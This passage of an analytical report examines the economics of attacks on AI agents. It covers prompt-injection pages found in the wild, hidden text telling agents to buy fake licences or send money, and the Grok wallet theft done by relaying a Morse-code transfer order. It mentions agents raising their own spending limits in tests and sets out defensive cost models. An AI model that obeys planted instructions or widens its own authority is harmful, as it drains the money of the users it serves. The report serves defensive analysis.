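Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw it found. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, so an attacker would have to make more than nine cents from every user to recover that $90. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such an attack was very unlikely to be profitable in 2025. Even companies with millions of users paid people who reported this kind of flaw an average of only $501.

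At the 13-fold rate, a cost of $90 would now be about $2. But the $270 didn't include paying people to check the results. If each of the 54 checks took 15 minutes at $20 an hour, they would have cost another $270. Cheaper models reduce that cost only if they also do the checking, and newer models can probably do much of it.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the argument further and describes neglected software as a "vast, previously uneconomical attack surface." *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) is more cautious. Brokers have paid millions of dollars for dependable ways into modern phones and browsers, and the paper warns that finding possible flaws cheaply doesn't bring that price down to the cost of running a model. The two papers mostly cover different targets. Cheap searches matter most for software that nobody had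 bothered to examine, whereas experts have examined modern phones and browsers for years.

### After the break-in

Two experiments have measured the cost of some of the steps that follow a break-in. In one, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could already run code on a large bank's website, and asked a model to send $500 to a certain account. The model worked through the site's menus and forms in 18 steps, using about a million tokens, which cost $3.

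The real bank would have stopped the payment, because it asks the customer for a second confirmation before sending money to someone new. The attacker would therefore have spent $3 to complete every step except the transfer. A cheaper model would reduce that loss, but the attacker would still gain nothing.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of a longer series of tasks. Their laboratory prototype used a model to do the work of a ransomware gang's staff on an already infected computer, from picking out the valuable files to writing a personal ransom note. One run used about 23,000 tokens, which they estimated would cost $0.70. That comes to $30 per million tokens, ten times the price in the bank test, so the estimate may be too high. They add that a small open model could bring the cost close to zero.

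In 30 runs on three kinds of machine, two open models picked out 63% and 69% of the sensitive files on average. A gang's staff might do better, but they would cost more than the 70 cents the AI costs.

Raz and colleagues conclude that gangs could now make money from smaller victims they used to ignore. They cite an average ransom of more than $2 million in 2025, when gangs preferred large targets. Their estimate leaves out the initial infection, the negotiation and the payment. Suppose one victim in ten replies to the ransom note, handling each reply costs the gang $30 of a person's time, and one victim in 100 pays $250. For every 100 victims, the gang takes in $250 but spends $70 on the model and $300 on talking to victims, so it would lose money even if the model were free.

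The same gang could make a profit if a model also did the talking. The claim therefore depends on how much of the crime can be automated. The 70 cents covers only the part that Raz and colleagues built.

### Choosing targets on a budget

Attackers also spend money on targets that turn out to be worthless. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving an AI attacker 20 target machines on an isolated network and a budget of $1 to $5 for running its model. Twelve of the machines were real and had known flaws, and the other eight were decoys, known as honeypots.

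The attacker either picked targets at random, divided its money evenly among them, or ranked them by how genuine they looked, how serious their flaws were and how much it had already spent on them. The table shows how many real machines it broke into, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Random choice | Even split | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
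| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

With $1, the method of choosing targets made no difference. The first success usually cost about 90 cents or more, so most runs ended without one. This illustrates, on a small scale, Herley's point that an attacker can run out of money before a sound plan pays off. With $5, ranking the targets got the attacker into 11 machines over three runs, compared with seven for random choice. The maximum was 12, because the model, a small one from early 2025, could break into only four of the real machines.

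What mattered most was a rule for giving up, which lowered a machine's rank as the attacker spent more on it. When Xie and colleagues removed this rule, the attacker did no better with $5 than with $1. Decoys were a smaller problem. An attacker that never checked whether it had entered one wasted 50 cents on each, and checking after entry cut this to about four cents. The check worked every time, but partly because the decoys in this test couldn't send data out of the network and the real machines could.

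These prices apply to a list of machines that already looked vulnerable. Even when a model does the searching, the cost of finding a target depends on how rare vulnerable machines are. Xie and colleagues put the cost of ruling out a machine with no known flaws at 0.2 to 0.3 cents. If only one machine in 1,000 were vulnerable, finding it would cost $2 to $3, more than the first break-in. If only one in 10,000 were, it would cost $20 to $30.

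Three runs per budget are too few to measure exactly how much careful choice helps. The real machines were practice targets built to be broken into, and breaking into them earned nothing.

### Are small victims now worth attacking?

All these results support part of the claim that AI makes small victims worth attacking. Work that once took a person hours now costs a few dollars or less. But a thief also has to cash out, and that has costs of its own. Let c be the cost of one attempt and p the chance that it works. Let R be the cost of cashing out one theft, such as recruiting a money mule, and f the share of the takings that the mule keeps. The smallest theft that pays is then

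L = (R + c/p) / (1 − f)

Suppose one attempt in 100 works, a mule costs $200 to recruit, and the mule keeps 10%. The first two figures are made up, and the third comes from Florêncio and Herley's example.

| Cost of one attempt | Smallest theft that pays |
|---|---|
| $20 (a person does the work) | about $2,440 |
| 50 cents (a model does the work) | about $280 |
| Nothing | about $220 |

Replacing the person with a model makes it profitable to attack a large new group of people, those who could lose between $280 and $2,440. Cheaper models make little difference after that. Even if AI were free, stealing $100 would lose money in this example, because the mule costs more than that.

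A shortage of money mules could protect small victims further. A gang with ten mules, each good for one transfer, wants to use them on the ten richest accounts it can get into. If AI lets the gang break into 1,000 accounts instead of 50 and check each balance, the ten it picks will probably be richer. Cheaper break-ins would then hurt wealthy people more, and the gang would leave most small accounts alone.

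The claim is stronger for crimes that don't need a money mule, such as stealing computing power or demanding a ransom in cryptocurrency. For a ransom, R is mostly the cost of negotiating, which a model may be able to do.

It is also stronger when the victim has an AI agent that can make payments. The bakery's agent pays invoices under $500 without asking, and a false invoice for $480 falls between the first two rows of the table. A thief who spent $20 of labour on each attempt would lose money on bakeries like this one. If a model did the work for 50 cents, the thief would make about $180 on each success, after paying for the failures. If the agent could also send money somewhere the bank can't recall it from, the thief wouldn't need the mule, and much smaller payments would be worth stealing.

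## Observed attacks on agents and the criminal market for them

Criminals choose their own targets and tend to drop attacks that don't make money, so their behaviour is better evidence of what is profitable than those experiments, where nobody had to make a living from the attacks. Criminals don't publish their results, so researchers rely on what attackers leave in public view, such as instructions planted on web pages, payments on cryptocurrency ledgers and advertisements for criminal tools.

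All of this evidence is easy to misread, because a planted instruction may never have worked on an agent and a tool on sale may never have sold. Other attacks leave no public trace. If the bakery's agent pays a false invoice, the owner may never learn whether hidden text hijacked the agent or the invoice just looked real.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a web archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages every month. Software first picked out pages with well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess each passage's purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

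The later steps remove articles that only discuss such attacks. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it describes. A simple search for text addressed to AI agents would flag that notice too.

Most of the real instructions that Google found were pranks or attempts to shape AI summaries or get assistants to recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages contained attempts to steal data. Others had commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

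Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot.

Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers, including most social media, as well as private emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Someone who wanted to hijack the bakery's agent would do better to email it than to put up a web page it might never open. The search also began with familiar phrases, so it would miss unusual wording and nearly all false-evidence attacks. It is best at finding attacks by people who don't much care which agent they reach, many of whom are pranksters.

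The security firm Forcepoint searched live websites for similar phrases. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten of the pages it found. Several read like jokes or self-promotion. One told agents to write a poem about corn, and another told them to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling", but people copying a joke from one another would also produce similar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google and Forcepoint published in the same week and that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

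In Unit 42's own monitoring data, the only aim in 28.6% of cases was to make an agent produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% were attempts to destroy data, and 9.5% were attempts to get harmful content past an AI moderator.

The most elaborate page in Unit 42's report belonged to a scammer selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Such a reviewer has the authority to let an advertisement reach thousands of people who can spend money, though it can't spend any itself. The scammer therefore had an obvious way to profit, and had put in far more work than the pranksters in the report. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working.

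### Pages that tell agents to pay

Some site owners have planted instructions for agents to send money. The table lists the examples from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by Unit 42, Sewani and Zscaler.

| What the agent is supposed to do | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe the user to a paid plan | Not stated | Unit 42 |
| Make a donation by card | Not stated | Unit 42 |
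| Buy a pair of running shoes | $45 | Unit 42; Zscaler lists the same site |
| Send money through PayPal | $5,000 | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| Make a donation by card, on another site | Not stated | Sewani |
| Buy a fake software licence | $3 | Zscaler |

None of the three reports documents an agent making a payment outside a test. The reports also overlap, so adding up their findings would count some pages twice. Zscaler traced the fake licence and the running shoes to a single operator, who had ten code repositories linking to similar sites.

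The fake licence is the most plausible of these scams. The operator disguised the page as software documentation and used hidden text to tell agents that they needed a $3 key to fix an error. A coding agent might come across the page while looking for help with a bug, and its user may well not require approval for a $3 purchase. The operator also offered the key to human visitors.

Zscaler tested the page, without using real money, on an agent that had a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested, or 15%. An ordinary agent's chance of paying could differ from that figure, because people use some models far more than others and many agents need approval for purchases.

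Even if 15% of agents able to pay did so, the scam would need many visits. An operator who had spent $150 would need 50 payments of $3 to recover it, or about 325 visits from agents able to pay. If only one visiting agent in 100 could pay, the operator would need 32,500 visits, which is a lot for a page about an obscure piece of software. However, the operator may have spent much less than $150 and could reuse the same text on all ten sites.

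Zscaler found that the operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the payments were larger than the price of the licence and may have come from earlier scams. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the models made the payments in Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. A count of thefts based on the database entry alone would therefore include one that nobody has shown to have happened.

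The $5,000 page is harder to take seriously and could as easily be a joke or an experiment. Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show that its author meant it for immediate use. But someone who had thought about spending limits would be unlikely to ask for $5,000. The author also chose PayPal, which can freeze accounts, and an account name that includes the word "shifty".

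### The theft from Grok's wallet

The best-documented theft through a hijacked agent happened in May 2026. It involved Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that lets people move cryptocurrency by posting on X.

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered Grok's wallet. Grok therefore had authority over a large sum of money that apparently no one at xAI was managing.

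The attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token. CryptoSlate's review suggests that this widened what the wallet was allowed to transfer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to send 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker, and the bot carried it out.

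BeInCrypto valued the tokens at about $150,000, TodayOnChain at $174,000 and the AI Incident Database at $200,000. The attacker probably got less than any of these figures, because few people trade DRB. The price crashed when the attacker sold, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, though it later recovered.

Bankr said the attacker returned about 80% of the money and that the rest was in dispute, while MEXC reported that all of it was returned in other cryptocurrencies. If Bankr is right, the attacker kept at most $30,000 to $40,000. A group called the DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return the money only after community members had found out the attacker's personal details.

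The attacker didn't keep everything, even though no bank could have reversed this transfer. This suggests that the risk of exposure can also limit what a thief keeps, at least when the thief is careless about hiding their identity.

In Herley's terms this was a targeted attack. Anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public blockchain, unlike the bakery's bank balance, so the attacker could see in advance that this wallet was worth attacking. The attacker also increased the agent's authority before using it. In the Cornell Tech and Yale tests, agents raised their own spending limits. Both cases show that the limits an attacker first finds may not be the ones that apply during the attack.

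TodayOnChain reports that Bankr then stopped acting on replies posted on X and gave users optional controls over where commands can come from. The first change removes some of the agent's authority to act on what strangers write, and it works even if Grok is as easy to fool as before.

We can't infer from one theft how often thefts occur. It is also hard to know which other losses to count. The report on MEXC's website mentions agents that sent tokens away or made disastrous trades, and an agent can do either without an attacker.

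### Tools for sale

A single thief can plan an attack like the one on Grok's wallet, but widespread crime usually needs tools that less skilled people can use. Proofpoint's July 2026 report *Notes from Underground* describes such tools for indirect prompt injection, sold on closed criminal forums with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

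The samples Proofpoint shows are meant to get agents to hand over financial records, spreadsheets and passwords. They suit assistants that read a firm's email and files. Such assistants were more common in mid-2026 than agents that could make payments. A buyer who obtained the files would still have to sell them, use them for fraud or demand a ransom, which would take more work than receiving a direct payment.

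Advertisements for these tools don't show that anyone has used them in an attack. Proofpoint hadn't seen criminals use these techniques regularly or on a large scale, and it told Cybersecurity Dive that it had found no evidence of specific attacks with the advertised tools. It also doubts that one of the samples would work, because the instructions sit in a part of the PDF that an agent may not read. Yaniv Miron, a researcher at the firm, said that most reporting on prompt injection had come from research and speculation (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*).

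The low price is also a reason to doubt that the tool works well. In the worked example from the economic model, a $150 attack on agents with a $500 limit brought in $1,000. Someone with a tool that reliably earned that much might prefer to use it rather than sell it, though the seller may have no money mules or may want a steady income at less risk.

Sellers have an incentive to attach AI to whatever they sell. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an old hacking program that a seller relaunched with a connection to Claude. The connection added more convenience than new ability. Sophos also saw an advertisement for a tool called Apex AI but had not checked whether it worked as advertised. Cybersecurity Dive, citing the security firm Trellix, describes a tool of the same name as offering "nation-state-level attack planning capabilities". The two accounts may differ only in how much each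 firm took from the advertisement.

### What criminals talk about and what they adopt

If attacks on agents paid well, we would expect criminals to discuss them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked at 97,895 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

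The researchers found no forum discussion of practical ways to exploit companies' use of language models, apart from some talk of badly made websites that AI had helped to write. Forum members mostly used AI for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which they had already automated in other ways. In a later sample that ran to July 2026, many more used AI for ordinary programming. Those who discussed agents mainly wanted them for dull administrative work.

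Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found a method that worked, guides and services for it would have appeared on the forums. The advertisements Proofpoint found look like the beginning of such a trade. Both findings can be right, because Hughes's team studied forums that anyone can join, while Proofpoint was watching closed ones. Both would be consistent with a few sellers operating among experienced criminals.

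One activity on the open forums does resemble an attack on agents. Members who run fake social media accounts and cheap websites have begun trying to get chatbots to recommend their products. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on a niche subject, but said this had not yet brought in any traffic.

This is close to a false-evidence attack, since the chatbot reads planted claims and repeats them. A chatbot that can only answer questions brings the person who planted the claims a visitor at best, but an agent that buys whatever it recommends could turn the same websites into a source of sales. People who already own hundreds of such sites could therefore profit when users let agents shop for them, without having to learn anything new.

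Criminals are often slow to change methods. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) studied a Russian market where members trade exploits for software flaws. Allodi joined under a false identity in 2011, lost access in 2013 when the market expelled inactive members after an arrest, and spent more than six months building a reputation elsewhere to get back in.

Allodi compared 38 packages on sale with the security firm Symantec's records of which flaws attackers exploited on a large scale. As a rule of thumb, the odds of large-scale use doubled when replies to an advertisement doubled, and halved when the price doubled. An exploit with a 20% chance of wide use (odds of 1 to 4) would have a chance of about 11% (1 to 8) at twice the price. Replies may partly reflect how well an exploit works, so the rule doesn't prove that interest causes use.

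The cheapest exploit kit in that market cost $150 to rent for about three weeks, and the average was nearly $700. The injection tools start at less than that, so price probably isn't holding buyers back. The number of replies to the advertisements would be more useful than the prices, but Proofpoint doesn't report that number or how many subscriptions anyone sold.

Allodi also cites research finding that attackers used the same exploits for two or three years before replacing them on a large scale. Proofpoint similarly suspects that criminals have little incentive to switch to attacking agents while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the market could stay small for some time even though the attacks work, then grow quickly once the old methods earn less or agents control more money.

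Hughes and colleagues suggest that the forums were also silent because most companies had not yet managed to hand whole jobs to agents, which left little for criminals to exploit. They expect new criminal markets to appear if that changes.

### When the number of possible attacks grows

Criminals also ignore most disclosed software flaws. Allodi cites research estimating that attackers exploit only about 15% of them, and a smaller share of recent ones.

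The number of exploited flaws can rise even if attackers exploit only a small share of those disclosed. Suppose researchers disclose 10,000 flaws one year and 20,000 the next. If attackers exploit 15% each year, the number they exploit doubles from 1,500 to 3,000. If the share fell to 10% in the second year, they would still exploit 2,000.

Counting exploited flaws doesn't measure harm, though. In another study that Allodi cites, the top 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks, so a few hundred more exploited flaws could add many victims or hardly any.

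Something similar may happen with agents. Researchers keep publishing new ways to hijack them, and criminals will probably never use most of these. But the number criminals do use could still grow as more are published, and one method that works on a popular agent could do more damage than all the rest.

### Who collects the evidence

Most of these reports come from firms that sell security products. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler each end by explaining how their products block the attacks they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon.

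Security companies' wording can make attacks on agents sound more serious than the evidence shows. Unit 42 rates an attack by what the attacker intended, because defenders rarely see which attempts succeed. An instruction telling agents to delete a database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent would obey it. Zscaler writes that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", although it ran them in a sandbox with no real money.

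The security firms' underlying facts seem more reliable than the adjectives they use to describe them. Google has a different interest, since it sells AI agents and presumably wants people to trust them, yet it found much the same mixture of pranks, self-promotion and crude attacks. The firms also published enough detail for readers to see that some of the pages described as dangerous look like jokes.

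Other interests reduce the number of attacks reported. Neither a company whose agent lost money nor the company that made the agent has much reason to announce the loss. Customers may not notice small losses. The firms that run agents could count attempted and successful attacks from their own records, but outsiders mostly see what is on public websites.

Cryptocurrency is an exception because anyone can see every transfer on the ledger. That may be why the best-documented theft involved a cryptocurrency wallet. Thieves have good reasons to prefer agents that can make irreversible payments, but cryptocurrency thefts would be overrepresented in the public record even if thieves had no such preference.

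### Do attacks follow authority?

The theft from Grok's wallet fits the idea well. The attacker targeted an agent with a large and visible balance, and apparently widened its permissions first. The scammer with the military glasses also put unusual effort into influencing a system whose approval was worth money. Both attackers wanted a particular kind of authority and had a plan to profit from it.

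The planted web pages are weaker evidence that giving agents more authority changes attackers' incentives. Most contain nothing that would earn their writers money, and writing a joke about corn takes the same effort whatever the agents reading it are allowed to do. The pages requesting payment show that people thought of the idea almost as soon as agents could pay, but not that anyone earned enough to continue.

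What this evidence can prove is limited because it covers attackers' behaviour before agents had most of this authority. Google's scan ended in February 2026, and Proofpoint and Hughes and colleagues stopped looking in July. Meta and OpenAI did not give large numbers of people agents that could shop until September. Attackers may also take years to respond, as bank fraudsters did after a similar change.

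Google expects attacks to grow because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. The 32% increase it reported doesn't establish that these are the causes, because the number of agents reading web pages was probably also growing, which would encourage both pranksters and thieves.

Repeating the scan on snapshots from late 2026 could help separate these explanations. If attackers mainly respond to the number of agents, pages that ask for money should increase about as fast as pages that ask for poems, but if they respond to authority, pages that ask for money should increase faster. Payment processors would still have to report whether any agent paid.

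## Defensive investment: how much to spend, where, and who pays

Every defence against hijacking has a drawback. If the bakery owner checks each invoice herself, she loses time. If she sets her agent's spending limit too low, it can't buy flour. Perfect protection would mean giving up the agent, so she has to decide how much risk to accept, as do banks, shops and the companies that make agents.

### The 37% rule

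The best-known answer to how much a firm should spend comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, a paper from 2002. Let t be the chance that someone attacks in a given year, v the chance that the attack succeeds, and D the damage if it does. A firm with no protection expects to lose t·v·D. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z), so the net benefit is

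t·D·(v − S(z)) − z

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only one dollar. It will buy the cheapest and most useful fixes first, so each later dollar reduces the loss by less. For the forms of S(z) that Gordon and Loeb considered, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection.

A simple case shows where the 1/e limit comes from. It assumes that each dollar spent on protection removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A firm with an initial expected loss of E then still expects to lose E·e^(−αz) after spending z, where α is the rate at which spending reduces risk. If protection is worth buying at all, the best budget is ln(αE)/α. As a share of E, this is ln(αE)/(αE), which is at most 1/e for any α.

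The table applies this to a firm that expects to lose $1,000 a year.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $279 | $144 |
| $200 | $359 | $289 |
| $400 | $317 | $577 |
| $700 or more | $0 | $1,000 |

Many firms should therefore spend well below 37%. A firm whose only options are expensive should spend nothing and accept the loss. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, adds that firms may get the best return from protecting moderately vulnerable information, because very weak systems can cost too much to fix and strong ones have little risk left to remove.

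Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the rule to agents. They count human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping as protection, and advise firms to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on all three combined. A firm without a record of what its agents did can't estimate that harm, so it can't tell whether it is spending too much or too little.

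The 37% figure depends on the model's assumptions. Other researchers later showed that without one of the technical assumptions, the best budget can reach 100% of the expected loss. For example, if a $900 product eliminates a $1,000 expected loss and nothing cheaper reduces it, the firm should buy the product.

### When the threat depends on the budget

Gordon and Loeb's model has a bigger weakness when applied to agents, because it holds t, the probability of an attack, fixed. Thieves may attack more often when a firm gives its agent more money. A fixed t is better suited to hazards like storms, whose frequency doesn't depend on the value of the property they might damage.

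Suppose a firm's agent can spend up to $5,000, and the firm expects to lose $1,000 a year to attacks. If the firm raises the limit to $50,000 and the threat stays the same, the expected loss becomes $10,000 and the ceiling on its security budget becomes about $3,700. But if the higher limit attracts three times as many attacks, the expected loss becomes $30,000 and the ceiling about $11,000. A firm that raises the limit but bases its budget on last year's attacks would then spend too little.

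Attackers' responses can also make protection more valuable than the model implies. Suppose a firm expects to lose $1,000 a year to theft, but for $600 a year it can make itself so unrewarding a target that thieves leave it alone. It avoids nearly all of the loss, so the protection is worth buying even though it costs 60% of the expected loss.

Only some defenders can reduce the number of attacks by spending more on protection. A thief who plants text for any agent to read doesn't know whether a particular bakery's agent is well protected, so the bakery owner's spending hardly changes how often her agent meets an attack. A company that provides a million agents can protect them all, which can make planting the text unprofitable for any thief. The company's spending therefore does more good per dollar, though it may not be the one that loses money when an attack succeeds.

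### Waiting to see what attackers do

A firm also has to decide when to spend. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, 2009) models a defender with several weak points who doesn't know which is cheapest to attack. The attacker finds and attacks the cheapest one, which shows the defender what to fix. If the defender is uncertain enough at the start, the best plan is to protect little at first and fix each weak point after it is attacked. Some firms that seem to neglect security may therefore be acting sensibly.

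Suppose a firm has five weak points. Each costs $100 to fix, and each successful attack costs the firm $150. Fixing everything in advance costs $500, while waiting to fix each point until after it is attacked costs $250 per point attacked. Waiting is cheaper if attackers give up after the first fix, costs the same if they use two points, and is more expensive if they use three or more.

The argument partly applies to agents. Criminals will probably use only a few of the published ways to hijack agents, so a firm that defended against all of them would waste most of its money.

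But waiting works only if the first loss is small and the firm notices it. An agent that can send $50,000 in cryptocurrency may lose all of it in the first attack. The bakery owner might also mistake a convincing fake invoice for a real one and never discover the attack. A low spending limit makes waiting safer because it caps the first loss. A developer whose model runs a million agents has less reason to wait, since the first attack could reach many of them at once.

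### How many layers of defence

Firms usually use several layers of defence. A false invoice may have to get past a spam filter, the agent's own training, a check on the payee's name and a spending limit. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how many layers a defender needs when AI lets attackers make a huge number of varied attempts.

If each layer fails against a share p of attacks, and the layers fail independently, an attack gets through n layers with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is

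L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

(These letters have different meanings from those in the attacker's profit formula.)

Lohn's example uses weak layers that fail 43% of the time. Ten of them keep the chance of a breach near one in a thousand against five attacks. Against a million attacks, they would let through about 216. By the formula, about 25 layers would bring the chance back to one in a thousand. Fifteen extra layers offset a 200,000-fold increase in attacks because each one more than doubles the number of attacks the firm can withstand.

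Putting 25 checks on a bakery's flour orders would be impractical, and Lohn acknowledges that extra defences can slow work down and annoy users. Stronger layers reduce the number needed. If each layer failed only 10% of the time, nine would be enough against the million attacks.

Real attackers learn from their failures. In Lohn's second model, a layer stays broken once the attacker has found a way past it, so the attacker needs about n(1 − p)/p attempts to get through them all. The defender's hope is to catch the attacker first. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, the chance that at least one of A attackers gets through unnoticed is

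1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))ᴬ

If 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which fails 5% of the time, and the defender notices 5% of attempts, the chance of a breach is just under 5%. Five such layers would be slightly safer against 100,000 attackers who each tried only once, so attackers' ability to learn from repeated attempts roughly triples the number of layers the defender needs. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed to break each one, or the share of attempts noticed would cut the chance of a breach to about one in 100 million.

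Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that a defender who catches an attacker repairs every broken layer. The model also leaves out the possibility that a repair made after one attack could stop other attackers.

This is hard to apply to agents mainly because attackers can practise in private, where the defender can't notice them. Under the model, detection then gives the defender no protection, even if there are many layers and the attacker can copy them all. By contrast, a thief can usually test a bank's fraud check only by attempting a payment, and each attempt might alert the bank.

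### Layers that fail together

Lohn's results also depend on the layers failing independently, but many firms build several layers on the same language model. One copy does the work, another screens its inputs and a third reviews its actions.

Suppose nine of the ten layers in Lohn's first example are copies of one model, and any text that gets past one copy gets past them all. The firm then has only two independent layers, and the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds rises from 0.1% to 64%.

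Even a much smaller shared weakness can let attacks through many layers. If one text in 10,000 gets past every layer, a million varied attacks will produce about 100 breaches, and adding more layers with the same weakness won't reduce that number.

Nobody appears to have measured how independently the defensive layers around real agents fail. But language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a debate among copies of one model gave Wang and Saxena's trading agent almost no protection against false news. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in any chain check its information against an independent source. For the bakery, that could mean phoning the mill on a number the owner already has.

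An extra layer can also give attackers something new to attack. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) models this in future mobile-phone networks. The defender can divide a network into modules with checkpoints between them, but each checkpoint also creates a possible way in. With no controls at any entry point, the divided network suffered 31% more damage than the undivided one. With both hardening and monitoring, it suffered less than half the damage of a well-protected undivided network.

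An AI monitor helps only if it stops more attacks than it makes possible. A monitor that reads everything a bakery's AI agent reads will also read the attacker's text. If the monitor can approve payments, an attacker who fools it can use that authority.

### How much autonomy to allow

The bakery owner could avoid most false invoices by reviewing every bill, but her time is worth money too. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of this choice. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors can spread from one unreviewed action to the next, at a rate set by β. The average cost per action is then

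T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

They illustrate how errors spread with an imaginary agent that orders supplies for a manufacturer, with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order. One vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the firm would overpay by about 333,000 rupees, more than six times the limit for one order. A clerk who misread the page once would probably have made one bad order.

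To find the cheapest level of autonomy, set the slope of T to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0

which gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

If the answer is above 1, the owner should review nothing, and if it is below 0, she should review everything. With h = 0.3c and β = 1.5, a* is 0.78, so she should review about a fifth of the agent's actions. (Darapaneni and colleagues describe h in this case as a third of c, but that would give 0.67.)

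The best level of autonomy falls quickly as the harm rises. These figures keep β at 1.5.

| Harm per unreviewed action, as a share of review cost | Best share to leave unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 100% or more | 0% |

Suppose reviewing a bill costs the bakery owner a dollar of her time, and one bill in 1,600 is a false invoice for $480. The expected harm is 30 cents per bill, so she should check about nine of the forty bills she gets each week. If thieves send twice as many false invoices, the expected harm rises to 60 cents per bill and she should check about 31.

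The owner's choice of autonomy may affect how often thieves attack. Suppose they prefer agents that nobody watches, so that the harm per action, h, doubles as autonomy, a, rises from 0 to 1. Then h is 0.3c·(1 + a), and the best level of autonomy falls from 0.78 to about 0.35. An owner who ignored this effect and chose 0.78 would expect to pay 0.73c per action but would actually pay 1.12c, which is more than the c it would cost to review every action.

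The model assumes that review catches every bad action. If it catches only a share k, the formula becomes a* = (c − kh)/(2βh). If the reviewer in the first example caught only half of bad actions, the lowest-cost choice would be to leave 94% of actions unreviewed. Poor review is worth little time, so an owner who approves bills without opening them should either read them properly or rely on other defences.

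Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has measured h or β for agents in real use, so the formula can't yet give any firm a reliable number. It also treats all actions alike, but in practice the owner would do better to check large bills and new suppliers first than to check at random.

### Which part of the attacker's profit to cut

Each common defence mainly reduces one or two terms in the attacker's profit formula.

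| Defence | What it reduces | How a thief may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on amounts | L, the amount available per agent | Take many small payments, or get the agent to raise its own limit |
| Narrow permissions | s, the share of agents with usable authority | Look for agents with wider permissions, or steal information instead |
| Reversible payments | m, the share left after cash-out | Move the money on before anyone complains |
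| Delays before payment | m, and L if the theft would repeat | Make the payment look too ordinary to question |
| Better detection and training | p, the success rate | Practise on the same model, or use false evidence |

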